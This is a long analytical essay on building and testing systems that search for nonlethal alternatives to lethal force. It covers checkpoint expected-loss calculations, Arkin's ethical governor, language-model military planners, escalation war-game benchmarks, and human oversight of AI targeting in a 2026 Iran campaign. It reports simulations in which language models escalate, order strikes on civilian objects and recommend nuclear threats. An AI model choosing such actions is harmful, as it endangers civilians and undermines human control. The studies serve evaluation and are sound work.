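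Tasers, which disable people with an electric shock, are the best-known alternative to shooting. In 2010 the Chicago police made them widely available to patrol officers. The economists Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger (2018) found that Taser use rose sharply, but at first officers seldom used Tasers in place of other force. After retraining, they more often used Tasers in place of both milder and more severe force. Fewer officers were hurt, but injuries to civilians did not fall, and Ba and Grogger found no evidence that officers fired their guns less.

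An invented example shows how this can cancel out the benefit. Suppose that Tasers prevent two shootings a year in a city and that half of such shootings are fatal, so Tasers save one life a year. If officers also use Tasers 1,000 times a year on people they could have calmed by talking, and one use in 1,000 is fatal, one of those people dies. Overall, Tasers then save no lives, and about 1,000 people are shocked unnecessarily.

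A department can limit this with rules. Engel and Cherkauskas cite studies in which police agencies with stricter conditions for using severe force had lower rates of lethal and nonlethal force, including Tasers and pepper spray. So a new weapon should have its own threshold for use, and seldom being fatal is not enough to justify using it. The objection applies less to speed bumps and lights, which rarely hurt anyone, than to shocks and dazzlers.

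### Did discretion find the alternatives?

Louisville officers were free to step back, talk or wait before they were trained in ICAT. They used force less after the training, while their discretion stayed much the same. The randomised trials therefore support training as the cause, at least for nonlethal force, rather than the idea that people find these options simply because they are free to look for them.

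In Afghanistan, much of the search for alternatives to shooting took place during planning. Officers had maps and time when they used their judgment to choose a sniper's position or decide what to study. When the car or the farmer appeared, the soldiers had to work with whatever the planners had given them.

Najaf is the main evidence for letting commanders use their judgment on the spot. Hughes needed no special equipment, and an earlier drill is unlikely to have told his soldiers to smile and kneel. A strict duty to continue the mission could have prevented him from withdrawing. This is a good reason to let commanders depart from a drill to use less force, but a weaker reason to let them use more, because improvising a reason to shoot is riskier than improvising a way to avoid shooting.

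On present evidence, most of the alternatives came from training, equipment and planning, and discretion mattered mainly because it let people use them. A soldier with complete freedom but no barrier, distance or time still has to choose between losing 2.2 lives and losing 2.7. To measure what discretion adds, an army would have to give two groups of units the same training, barriers and lasers, and let only one group depart from the drill.

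## Building AI systems that search for nonlethal options

In Louisville and Afghanistan, people worked out most of the alternatives to shooting in advance. Software could keep searching for alternatives while the car approaches, but only if its designers build it to do so. Most targeting software only determines whether something is a target. A system designed to find the least harmful way to achieve the purpose has to produce a plan.

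### From purpose to plan

Designers would first have to state the system's purpose. At a checkpoint, it might be to keep bombs away from people while letting ordinary traffic through. If they instead tell the system to neutralise threats, shooting will score well.

The system then builds plans from a library of signals, barriers, movements and pauses. Ten basic actions make 10,000 four-step plans, few for a computer but far more than a gunner could consider. For each plan, the system predicts what would happen if the driver were a bomber and if he were harmless, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

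Next it removes any plan that the law or the unit's orders forbid. It should do this before ranking the plans, because if a ban were only a penalty in the score, a large enough expected benefit could outweigh it. It ranks the remaining plans by expected loss:

L(a) = p × B(a) + (1 − p) × C(a)

Here B(a) is the expected number of deaths from plan a if the driver is a bomber, and C(a) is the expected number if he is harmless. Finally, the system carries out the best plan or asks a person, and starts again when new information arrives. Engineers have built and simulated parts of this sequence, but applying the whole sequence to lethal decisions still seems to be only a proposal.

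The system should include waiting among its possible actions, because a pause to look can reveal whether the driver is a bomber. The table uses the earlier checkpoint example, with a 27 percent chance that the driver is a bomber. It assumes that a pause always reveals this, and that the soldiers can then stop any bomber who has not yet detonated and let everyone else go.

| Plan | Deaths if a bomber | Deaths if harmless | Expected loss |
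|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 10 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Fire | 0 | 3 | 2.19 |
| Pause to look, half of bombers detonate meanwhile | 5 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Raise the barrier | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Pause to look, one bomber in ten detonates meanwhile | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

Looking is the best plan if 10 percent of bombers detonate during the pause, but the barrier is much better if 50 percent do. The two plans are equally good at about 14 percent. If a system can narrow the rate only to either 10 or 50 percent, looking is the better choice only when the system assigns a probability of at least 91 percent to the lower rate.

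It would be very hard to be that sure, because few checkpoints encounter a bomber. The estimate would probably come from a handful of attacks elsewhere or from a simulation based on a guess.

A planner can rely less on the guess by combining actions. If the soldiers raise the barrier and then look, a bomber who detonates during the pause does only a tenth of the usual harm. The expected loss is 0.13 lives if one bomber in ten detonates and 0.24 if half do, lower in both cases than with either action alone. A system that ranked only single actions would not find this plan.

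A longer list of plans also creates a problem, because the more plans the system compares, the more it tends to underestimate the deaths from the one that looks best. Suppose the true number of expected deaths is 0.5 for each of 20 plans, but the system's estimates are typically off by 0.2 in either direction. The lowest of the 20 estimates will then be about 0.13 on average, because the search selects the plan whose deaths it has underestimated most. Designers can limit this by giving less weight to uncertain predictions, or by preferring plans that do well under several different assumptions, as raising the barrier and then looking does here.

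### Designs that can only veto

The best-known attempt to build restraint into a lethal machine is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor. This software checks every lethal action that the machine's other software proposes before the controls carry it out. Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype in 2009 and tested it on a simulated drone. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

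The governor's rules, called constraints, are prohibitions or obligations written in a logical form that a computer can compare with the facts. One prohibition applies when the software has identified a target near a cultural landmark. The governor stores constraints drawn from the laws of war in long-term memory, where any change requires special two-key permission, and stores the rules of engagement for a particular mission in short-term memory.

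The governor first checks whether the system's confidence in its identification of the target meets a threshold that people set before the mission. It then checks the prohibitions, any of which can block the attack. If none applies, it checks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the drone does not fire, even at a lawful target. This requirement would have protected the girl with the goats in Scharre's story, unless somebody had given an order that covered scouts.

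If an obligation does apply, the governor checks whether the attack is proportionate. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries different release positions. It discards any that would break a prohibition and keeps the one that would do the least harm. A table sets how much harm is acceptable for each of five levels of military necessity. The lowest level allows no collateral damage, the second allows a little, and the highest allows a lot. If the best position would do too much harm, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it vetoes the attack.

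In one simulated mission, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had a hospital to its west, an apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, although it might kill anyone in the taxi.

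The second case shows how narrow the search is. In the prototype's invented weapon data, the bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had only a 20 percent chance but could hurt civilians only within 20 feet. The drone carried four Hellfires, and if their chances were independent, firing all four would have had a 59 percent chance of success. A commander might well prefer that to the bomb. The algorithm never compares the two options because it stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable.

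It also compares only ways of attacking. The options did not include following the convoy until it was away from the hospital and the taxi. After a veto, the governor can signal another part of the system to replan, but the prototype drone resumed its mission instead.

A veto without an alternative can increase the expected number of deaths. If the governor at the checkpoint allowed fire only when the chance of a bomb was at least 50 percent, it would block fire at a car with a 27 percent chance of carrying one. With no other option, the soldiers would hold fire, and the expected loss would rise from 2.2 lives to 2.7. There can be good legal reasons to accept that increase.

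Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a simpler design, which they call "minimally just" AI. A person chooses the target and orders the strike. The weapon can only abort the strike, which it does if its sensors detect a protected symbol, protected site or sign of surrender that the planners had not expected. One case they want to prevent is a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. Their design is only a proposal. They consider the ethical governor the most advanced prototype of a more ambitious kind of system, but think its complicated reasoning about proportionality could introduce fatal mistakes of its own.

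The main attraction of a weapon that can only withhold force is that it cannot choose a new victim. It can still make mistakes. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 ordered strikes would hit civilians nobody knew about. If the weapon detects the civilians in 80 percent of those cases and wrongly aborts 2 percent of the other strikes, it will correctly abort 16 strikes and wrongly abort about 20. That may be a good trade for planned strikes, since the military can usually try again later, but at a checkpoint a wrongly aborted strike lets a bomber through.

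An enemy could also paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is a war crime, that planners could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that the weapon responds only to symbols the planners did not expect. They also discuss altered stop signs that one image classifier misread every time. A second team found that software that first located the sign in the scene read it correctly every time. The second result is encouraging, but an enemy who keeps trying new disguises is a harder case than a road sign in an experiment.

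A missile that aborts in flight still has to come down somewhere. Galliott and Scholz propose that it switch to a failsafe, so somebody has to choose a harmless place for it to go, and the veto system needs a small planner of its own.

In 2018, Lewis suggested a related use of AI. Software could monitor the area around a target and warn planners when their estimate of civilian harm was too low or out of date. The planners would still have to search for an alternative themselves.

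### Language models as planners

Arkin's governor could select only from the weapons and positions its programmers had listed, whereas a language model can suggest actions outside any such list. Armed forces have begun to use language models in planning.

COA-GPT, an early example from 2024, used GPT-4 Turbo to generate courses of action quickly for US Army planning, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *WARBENCH*. They warn that a planning system that scores its plans only by enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the errors of attrition warfare.

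*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to build prototypes for working headquarters. In March 2025, the Pentagon awarded the project to a team that includes Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. The software is meant to draft operation plans and test courses of action in automated war games, with people overseeing the work.

An agent is a model that can use tools and carry out several steps towards a goal. In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy for using agents at every stage from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, explains that an agent could recognise that it lacks enough evidence, stop, and direct another sensor at the target before recommending anything. But software would then decide what to investigate and how to interpret the results,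 which Davidovic thinks leaves too little to human judgment. She says it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents.

It is easier to establish how well models understand a military problem. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the stage of planning in which staff define the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten crises, and another model graded the briefs against them. The grading model agreed with the majority of a panel of human planners slightly better than the planners agreed with one another.

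The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, passed 62 percent of the items. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58 percent for points stated in a single document, 49 percent for points that required combining several facts, and 33 percent for judgments the model had to infer. The models passed 72 percent of the items on constraints but only 38 percent of those on decisions the commander would later face. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so these scores don't show whether the models were worse than officers.

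At least 60 percent of the failures were omissions. For a system that is supposed to find alternatives, an omission is worse than a rash suggestion, because a filter such as the ethical governor can remove a rash plan but cannot add a good one that the model did not generate.

Asking the same model several times may help. If it mentions the barrier in 30 percent of its answers, and the answers are independent, five answers have an 83 percent chance of including it at least once. Inconsistency makes a model a poor adviser, but it can make the model a better source of ideas if something else checks them. Repeating the question won't help if the model would never suggest a barrier.

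Options can also be varied without being good. For example, 19 of 20 different ways to stop a car might fail. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) has plan-generating agents compete against synthetic opponents and reports that the agents' lists contain diverse options. But experts have not yet validated the scenarios, and its developers warn against using it for real planning.

### What models choose in war games

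A planning system must also choose well among its options. Most public tests of this have put language models in charge of simulated countries in a crisis. These games are very different from decisions at a checkpoint, but they show whether models choose milder options when available.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. In each game, a model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first, and none reduced the tension over the course of a game. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose a violent or nuclear action.

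Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment to find out what would reduce escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran ten games with each setting. The settings included temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is.

| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
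| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to write down ways to de-escalate first | 2.76 | −57% |

The most effective change amounted to ordering the model to look for milder options before choosing. It worked much better than giving the model facts about escalation. Nuclear actions also fell to zero, although there had been only about six across the ten original games. The study tested only one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so some of the restraint may have led to defeat.

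Lowering the temperature probably works by removing rare, erratic choices, so it would help less with a model that consistently prefers a bad option. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Nearly all of those answers recommended threats. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

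Most of the models were far less consistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not others. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points and GPT's by 4.2, but had no significant effect on five of the models.

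In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides analysed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose an action from a list that ran from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to make concessions or withdraw, even when losing badly. The list already included milder options, so adding more would not have been enough to change this.

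The game's design may explain part of this. The models played leaders with assigned personalities, were told in some scenarios that an opportunity might not come again, and often lost when they showed restraint. GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline and lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75 percent. By Payne's breakdown, the two sets of games largely used different crises, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The result is still worrying for a checkpoint, where there is always a deadline, because a system that holds back in an untimed test may behave differently with four seconds left.

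There is little evidence on whether people would have done better in these games. Payne cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models have since replaced or joined the ones in all these studies, and Jensen and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the versions they tested. The studies are therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for measuring what current models do.

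### Civilian targets and legal limits

Drinkall tested how models select targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as countries in 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions. All three ordered attacks on civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 such attacks per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. Drinkall also scored each action by the civilian casualties it might cause. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test would have understated the potential harm to civilians.

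Li and colleagues tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios posed legal dilemmas such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. They calculated compliance by dividing the number of lawful recommendations by the number of times a legal limit applied. The leading commercial models mostly stayed within the law, but small models designed to run on portable equipment broke it in nearly 70 percent of cases. Making the models reason step by step before answering reduced violations.

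The weak results for small models matter most for weapons that lose contact with headquarters, because a drone whose radio is jammed has to use a model that fits on its own computer. Removing information from the scenario also made performance much worse, as did compressing a model to make it fit. Tests of a large model in a data centre therefore don't show how well a smaller version will work on a drone.

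Neither study measured whether models could find a nonlethal alternative. Li and colleagues scored tactical quality by target selection, use of resources, timing and protection of one's own forces. A plan that achieved the purpose without an attack would have had no target selection to score. A model could do well on such a test by choosing lawful targets, even if it failed to propose closing the road when that would have been enough.

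### Testing whether a system finds the alternative

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has supported two programmes on how machines make hard decisions. One of them, In the Moment, announced in 2022, began with medical triage, where experts may disagree about whom to treat first. Researchers tried to match an algorithm's priorities to those of trusted human decision-makers. This approach suits cases with no agreed answer, but an algorithm scored on its agreement with people would get little credit for finding a good option that none of them had considered.

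The other programme aims to measure how ready an autonomous weapon is to act legally and ethically in a particular mission. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe the scoring method they are developing. They would simulate many variants of a mission and record what the weapon does in each. The score combines a number for legal compliance, where 0 means illegal and 1 means barely legal, with letters for ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm or reasoning about context in difficult choices.

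Their example is the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi, the same case used to test the ethical governor in 2009. They also discuss child soldiers, whom the law may allow a soldier to shoot in self-defence, and ask whether there is an alternative. That is the right question, but a weapon could get a high legal score without determining whether an alternative exists.

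A tester could measure how well a system searches for nonlethal options by using two sets of cases written by experts. The first set would contain cases in which the experts know of at least one workable alternative to lethal force, and the second would contain cases in which they looked hard and found none. The tester would record the share of cases in the first set for which the system finds a workable alternative. If it proposes one the experts missed, they could try it in a simulation and add it to the list of known alternatives if it works. The second set would show how often the system proposes an alternative that would fail.

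Both measures are necessary, as an invented comparison shows. System A finds a nonlethal alternative in 90 percent of the cases where one exists, but proposes a useless one in 50 percent of the cases where none exists. For system B, the figures are 70 and 5 percent. Suppose every case is like the checkpoint with a 27 percent chance of a bomber. Finding the barrier instead of firing saves 1.82 lives on average. Relying on a useless alternative has the same result as holding fire, which loses 0.51 more lives on average than firing.

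| Cases with a workable alternative | Lives saved by A in 200 cases | Lives saved by B in 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 138 | 125 |
| 20 of 200 | −13 | 21 |

System A is better where alternatives are common, but where they are rare it does more harm than a rule of always firing. A test with an unrealistic mix of cases could therefore favour the wrong system. Testers should also report the number of missed attackers separately.

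Testers should count harm from nonlethal force separately, including drivers who crash into barriers and people injured by lasers. Because people are tempted to use nonlethal weapons too often, the tests should also include many ordinary drivers who need no intervention. Without them, testers would miss the flaw in a system that raises the barrier for every car, since it would find the nonlethal alternative in every dangerous case.

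Testers should also run each case many times, because five runs would usually miss a disastrous proposal that a model makes in 1 percent of its answers. They should vary details that ought not to affect the answer, such as the order of the options, as well as details that should affect it, such as the time available.

The hardest cases to design are those in which every listed option is bad. Jensen and colleagues tested something similar by adding "none of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation and 39 percent of answers in the other areas. In arms control, where the only choices were to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Two experts examined all 40 alternatives the models proposed and found that most combined or qualified options already on the list. Of the 12 that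 clearly departed from the model's usual choice, eight were milder and four were more forceful.

This suggests that a fixed list can hide restraint that a model would otherwise show, though the sample is small and nobody tested whether the proposals would work. A tester at a checkpoint could go further by removing the barrier from the list of options but leaving it in the description of the scene, where a good system would notice it. If there is no barrier, the system should report that its best plan still carries a high expected loss, instead of presenting that plan as a solution. If a commander received that report from the same checkpoint every night, they would know to send the next barrier there.

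## Dividing the decision between rules, machines and people

When a planning system calculates a high expected loss for even its best plan, someone has to decide what to do. Armed forces usually want a person to make that decision, with the power to overrule the machine, because a person may notice something the machine missed. Courts, employers and hospitals already give people this power, and researchers have measured whether their involvement makes the results better or worse.

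### Do people improve on the machine?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that it lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

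In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) report a similar result from fifteen firms that introduced a test rating applicants for low-skilled service jobs as green, yellow or red. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available, but those who made more of these exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been acting on useful private knowledge, their exceptions should have improved the results.

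The less accurate a machine is, the more people can improve on its decisions. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a randomised trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw a risk score for some defendants but not others. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse.

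The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better alone, while adding the AI raised it by 0.46 where people were better.

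| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In nearly all of these experiments, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. They are therefore good evidence about how people approve a machine's recommendations, but much weaker evidence about other ways of dividing the work between people and machines. Few of the tasks involved danger, and none can show how a gunner would behave.

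### When an override helps

Suppose that there are only two possible decisions and that the machine is right in a share m of cases. A person overrides it in a share o of cases, and a share q of those overrides are correct. Each correct override removes a mistake and each wrong one adds a mistake, so the share of right decisions becomes

m + o × (2q − 1).

Overriding a machine's decisions improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, a person who overrides one case in ten at random will be correct in only 10 percent of those cases, and overall accuracy will fall from 90 to 82 percent. To break even, the person has to pick cases in which the machine's error rate is five times its overall rate. If the machine is right only 60 percent of the time, the error rate in those cases has to be only 1.25 times the overall rate.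 People therefore need better reasons for overriding as machines improve.

A good reason to overrule the machine is usually a fact that it doesn't have, as in a broken-leg case. Suppose a machine at the checkpoint estimates a 30 percent chance that a car is carrying a bomb, above the 23 percent threshold for firing. A gunner then sees passengers in the car. In the earlier example, seeing passengers divided the odds of an attack by 25, so the chance falls to 1.7 percent and he should hold fire.

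But if the machine's camera had already counted the passengers, the 30 percent estimate would already take them into account, and the gunner would be using the same fact twice. He can correct the machine reliably only if he knows what went into its estimate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists made this kind of mistake. They treated their own reading and the AI's as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy.

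An employer or a court could try to restrict overrides to the people who are good at them. They would need about 190 overrides with known outcomes to reliably tell someone who is right 60 percent of the time from someone who is guessing. A gunner at a checkpoint won't make that many, though a bail judge eventually may.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by having students monitor a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to report certain events, students responded correctly to 59 percent of them, compared with 97 percent among students who had no aid. Students followed the aid's incorrect recommendations 65 percent of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted the aid.

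Better machines may make the people who use them less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI tools of different quality and found that those with the better tool paid less attention and judged applicants less accurately.

Training may help, but a little knowledge of AI can lead people to rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more tended to trust it too much, but this levelled off as knowledge grew.

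People also dismiss correct warnings, especially when they are in a hurry or the system has often raised false alarms. A reviewer can fail by agreeing with the machine too readily or by ignoring it. The US campaign against Iran in 2026 has raised concerns about both.

### What is known about AI targeting in Iran

The Pentagon has been open about using AI in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. In *Written Statement for the Record*, its chief AI officer, Stanley (2026), told Congress that two data systems had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours, so "seconds" probably refers to individual steps.

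One of the two is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Project Maven software for scanning drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that the system combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications, ranks targets, and suggests which unit should attack them and how. Accounts differ on how much of this its language model did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents.

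The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. She thinks the ability to cross-check them is eroding. A calculation with invented figures shows why it might be. Suppose reviewers have 500 working hours a day between them, and 2 percent of proposed targets are wrong. With 1,000 targets, they can spend 30 minutes on each. If they catch 80 percent of the mistakes, 4 wrong targets get through. With 5,000 targets, they have 6 minutes for each. If they catch only 20 percent of the mistakes, 80 wrong targets get through, twenty times as many, even though the machine's error rate is still 2 percent.

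Not every processed target is attacked; by Klare's figures, US forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days. There is little public evidence about how accurate Maven is. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, in which human analysts correctly identified 84 percent of objects and Maven about 60 percent, falling to under 30 percent in bad conditions. Those figures are too old to describe the system the Pentagon used in Iran.

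### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter gives the reported toll as at least 175 people, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. According to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), U.S. military investigators provisionally concluded that the United States was responsible.

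The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Reviewers examined the building several times, but nobody updated the database. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

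Commanders may also have had a more general warning that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that databases contained such warnings. According to unnamed sources, senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", to provide targets quickly at the start of the war. If so, people overrode a correct warning.

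AI's role is much less certain. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They say the compound was probably on a list that analysts had built up over decades, and that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but he also writes, citing a preliminary military assessment, that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision. He then quotes officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The list is not public.

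In March, Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had checked the target, according to Common Dreams. An investigator from outside the responsible command submitted findings in April, but in late July Kaine was still asking when the Pentagon would release them.

The best-supported explanation is therefore an old human mistake in a database. AI could still have contributed by ranking the site, planning the attack or adding to the number of targets that people had to review, but there is no public evidence that it did so in the school's case. US forces also made terrible targeting mistakes before the current systems existed. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten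 civilians, seven of them children.

Albergotti suggests AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search would have turned up the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. That is a good argument for having software check target lists against current public sources. But Maven was in use on the day the missile hit the school, and such a check would help only if the military set it up and acted on its warnings.

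On 16 September, a human rights commission of the US Congress held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgment.

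Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, was another witness listed in the hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). He argued that a system's degree of autonomy matters less than whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions. The evidence from Minab supports him, because by every official account people approved the targets in Iran, and their approval did not protect the school.

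### Four ways to share the decision

When a person approves each attack, the machine proposes a target and shows its evidence, and the person accepts or refuses. The person can catch a mistake by noticing something the machine did not use, such as the coloured clothes that made the helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stop. Approval does not catch mistakes in data that the person and the machine share, and it does not help against attackers the machine never reports.

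How well human approval works depends heavily on whether the person judges independently of the machine. Suppose each would wrongly agree to attack 10 percent of harmless targets. If their mistakes are independent and both must agree, they will attack 1 percent of harmless targets. If the person simply accepts the machine's recommendation 70 percent of the time and judges independently otherwise, they will attack 7.3 percent. Having the person judge the target before seeing the recommendation would protect against this, but it takes time, and armies are trying to save time.

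A machine veto also requires the person and the machine to agree, but the person chooses the target and the machine checks it afterwards. A commander's rank and the urgency of war do not affect the check. A rule blocking any attack based on images more than a year old would have stopped the Minab strike until somebody obtained newer ones, provided that commanders could not switch it off. A veto catches only the dangers its designers anticipated, and it blocks some justified attacks. It can also make planners careless. If it catches two thirds of bad strikes but planners who rely on it order three times as many bad strikes, just as many civilians will die as without it.

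Under deferral, the machine handles cases of a defined kind and passes the others to a person. Suppose the machine is right in 95 percent of easy cases and 60 percent of hard ones, while a person is right in 85 percent of easy cases and 80 percent of hard ones. If four fifths of cases are easy, the machine alone is right 88 percent of the time and the person alone 84 percent. Giving the easy cases to the machine and the hard ones to the person produces the right decision 92 percent of the time.

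Medicine offers some evidence that assigning each case to either a machine or a person can work. In *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis* (2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested a deferral system on past breast scans from Britain. Compared with doctors' usual readings, it produced 25 percent fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and it cut the doctors' workload by 66 percent. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

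Deferral misses mistakes that the machine makes with high confidence, because only cases the machine flags as difficult go to a person. If the machine in the example failed to flag half of the hard cases, accuracy would fall from 92 to 90 percent. A Patriot system made this kind of mistake in 2003 when it misclassified an American jet as a ballistic missile, a target such a system should handle by itself.

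The doctors also had time to look at the scans they received. Cummings notes in Technology and Society that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react. A gunner who receives only the hardest cases, each with three seconds left, also has to understand the scene in that time. A deferral system therefore needs a safe default for when nobody answers, such as raising the barrier, since a system that fires by default isn't really deferring to the gunner.

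With preset limits, people specify the area, the period, the kinds of target and the number of attacks, and the machine selects targets within those limits. The limits prevent some errors, such as an attack outside the area. They can also reduce the harm from a fault that every copy of a program shares, for example by making each weapon stop after three attacks. But the machine can still make mistakes within the limits, and people can choose bad limits, as the Russian operators did when they sent a drone to find a target at a petrol station.

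Limits also go out of date. Suppose civilians arrive at an abandoned compound once every ten hours on average. The chance that someone has arrived is about 5 percent half an hour after the last check and 70 percent after twelve hours. A short time limit may therefore protect civilians better than a long list of permitted targets.

These arrangements can be combined. An air defence system could act alone on fast objects inside a narrow corridor and refer everything else to a person, while a separate program could block fire at any aircraft that another radar has reported as friendly. This would address several of the faults in the Patriot case, but only if the second radar's data were independent and reached the program.

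### Moving human judgment earlier

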